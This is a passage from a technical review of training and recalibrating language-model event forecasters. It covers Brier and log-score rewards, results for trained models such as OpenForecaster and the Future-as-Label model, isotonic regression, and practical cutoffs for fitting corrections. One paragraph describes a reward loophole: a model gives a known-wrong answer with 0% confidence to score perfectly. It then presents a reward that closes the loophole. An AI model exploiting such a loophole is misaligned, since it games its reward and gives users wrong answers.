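Training can change the forecasts a model makes in the first place, but only if the reward depends on the exact probability. A Brier reward is minus the squared error, so reporting an event's true chance gives the best expected reward (see the section on measurement). A right-or-wrong reward is 1 if the forecast is on the correct side of 50%, so forecasts of 70% and 99% always get the same reward. The table shows the expected value of both rewards for an event with a true chance of 70%.

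| Forecast | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.70 | −0.246 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.210 |
| 99% | 0.70 | −0.294 |

Zhuang and colleagues note that a reward can penalise errors more heavily at some probabilities than at others and still be highest on average when the forecast equals the true chance. A developer can therefore penalise errors more at high probabilities, for example, if a user's decisions may depend on those forecasts.

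If the model also chooses the answer, as in open-ended questions, a Brier reward alone has a loophole. A model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues, whose work on confidence in maths answers came up earlier, describe a reward by Damani and colleagues that closes it:

reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus (confidence − correctness)²

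If the answer has a chance q of being right and the model reports q, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the model should pick the answer most likely to be right and state its true confidence.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, its ECE fell, but its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training changes how likely the model is to write a given number in proportion to how often it already writes it, and the model rarely wrote numbers below 50%. Fine-tuning the model first on examples that covered the whole confidence scale improved both measures. The study used maths and reasoning problems, and event forecasts may be less affected because models already give many events low probabilities.

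### What training has achieved on events

In an early attempt summarised by Murphy, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on past Polymarket questions. It reached a Brier score of 0.190, similar to the scores of the leading models at the time. Their later paper, *Future-as-Label* (2026), trains a 32-billion-parameter model using the log score as the reward. On 500 generated questions and 293 from Metaculus, the trained model beat both the median of repeated runs of the original model and a 235-billion-parameter model without this training. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster-8B on the OpenForesight data, about 52,000 questions generated from news, with a reward that combines accuracy and the Brier score.

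Dai and colleagues tested the *Future-as-Label* model and OpenForecaster on 1,614 questions of their own, along with the Qwen3 model each was trained from. A ranking score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-32B with isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.662 |
| *Future-as-Label* model | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.677 |
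| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-8B with isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.638 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.663 |

Training clearly improved both models' calibration, but isotonic regression on the original models did at least as well with a tiny fraction of the compute. Isotonic regression had a slight advantage in this comparison because its fitting questions came from the same two platforms as the test questions. Training improved the ranking of forecasts more than isotonic regression did. Isotonic regression also helped after training, lowering OpenForecaster's Brier score from 0.157 to 0.139.

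Trained models can also do poorly on new kinds of question. On the Kalshi questions, the *Future-as-Label* model had a Brier score of 0.258 and an ECE of 0.159, both worse than the untrained Qwen3-32B (0.238 and 0.097). OpenForecaster improved on its original model, lowering the Brier score from 0.258 to 0.244 and the ECE from 0.116 to 0.093.

A single outcome is a noisy reward, because a model that correctly gives an event a 70% chance still loses reward if the event doesn't happen. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from rewarding the model for matching the prices of heavily traded markets. The price is much less noisy than the outcome, but a model trained this way will also learn the market's errors. Xu et al. describe FutureWorld, a system in which a model gathers evidence on open questions and gets its reward when they resolve. This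 prevents the model from seeing outcomes before it makes its forecasts, but training has to wait for the events.

StartLux-Decision is a family of models that choose among listed options and give each a probability. The models are trained to write reasoning that improves the probabilities given by a frozen copy, with a penalty for excessive length. On 2,986 test questions, this training lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 9.0 to 8.1 percentage points. Fitting a temperature lowered the error to 3.1 points without the training and 3.2 with it, so the training made little difference to the final calibration. The test questions covered tasks such as classification and checking policies. On future events in FABench, the 27-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than predicting the base rate, as described in the section on current models.

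Several of these results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Staff at Bridgewater, an investment firm, wrote *AIA Forecaster*. Lightning Rod Labs, which builds forecasting models, released the *Future-as-Label* model, and StartLux staff helped test StartLux's models. The comparison by Dai and colleagues is more independent, except for the results of their own calibrator.

### Whether correction can improve discrimination

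Recalibrated probabilities are a better guide to when to act. A common objection is that recalibration makes a poor forecaster look respectable without adding information about which events will happen. This is true of Platt scaling with a positive slope and of isotonic regression, because they never reverse the order of two forecasts.

Methods that use more information can change the order of the forecasts. Averaging ten runs raised Qwen3-32B's ranking score from 0.661 to 0.700, while the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator raised it to 0.686 and the *Future-as-Label* training to 0.677. The average still needed recalibrating, with an ECE of 0.097. Even with the best correction, the models scored far worse than the mean human forecast, which had a Brier score of 0.061 and a ranking score of 0.958 on these questions. The human forecasters may have had access to later news than the models did.

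### What to do with the resolved forecasts available

The cutoffs below are rough. They assume independent questions and a model about as miscalibrated as the one in the 200-question example.

1. With fewer than about 50 resolved forecasts, average five to ten runs and don't fit a correction. Save every raw forecast with its date, model version and prompt, because later corrections depend on them.
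2. From 50 to 200, estimate the slope of the averaged forecasts to see whether they are overconfident or hedged. If the error is large, fit a rule with a penalty that keeps a close to 0 and b close to 1, and use it only if it improves the score on questions left out of the fitting.
3. From 200 to 1,000, fit a and b without the penalty. Add an intercept for each topic if the topics have clearly different errors, and keep a penalty on those intercepts.
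4. Above 1,000, compare isotonic regression with the two-number rule on the most recent questions. Isotonic regression is worth using if the reliability diagram shows an error that a straight line in log-odds can't describe.
5. With 5,000 or more, consider training a calibrator that reads the question, or the forecasting model itself. Compare the result with the recalibrated average of several ordinary runs, which is cheaper and may be just as good.

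After any change of model, prompt, search tool or question source, forecasters should use the raw forecasts until they have tested the old correction on new outcomes.
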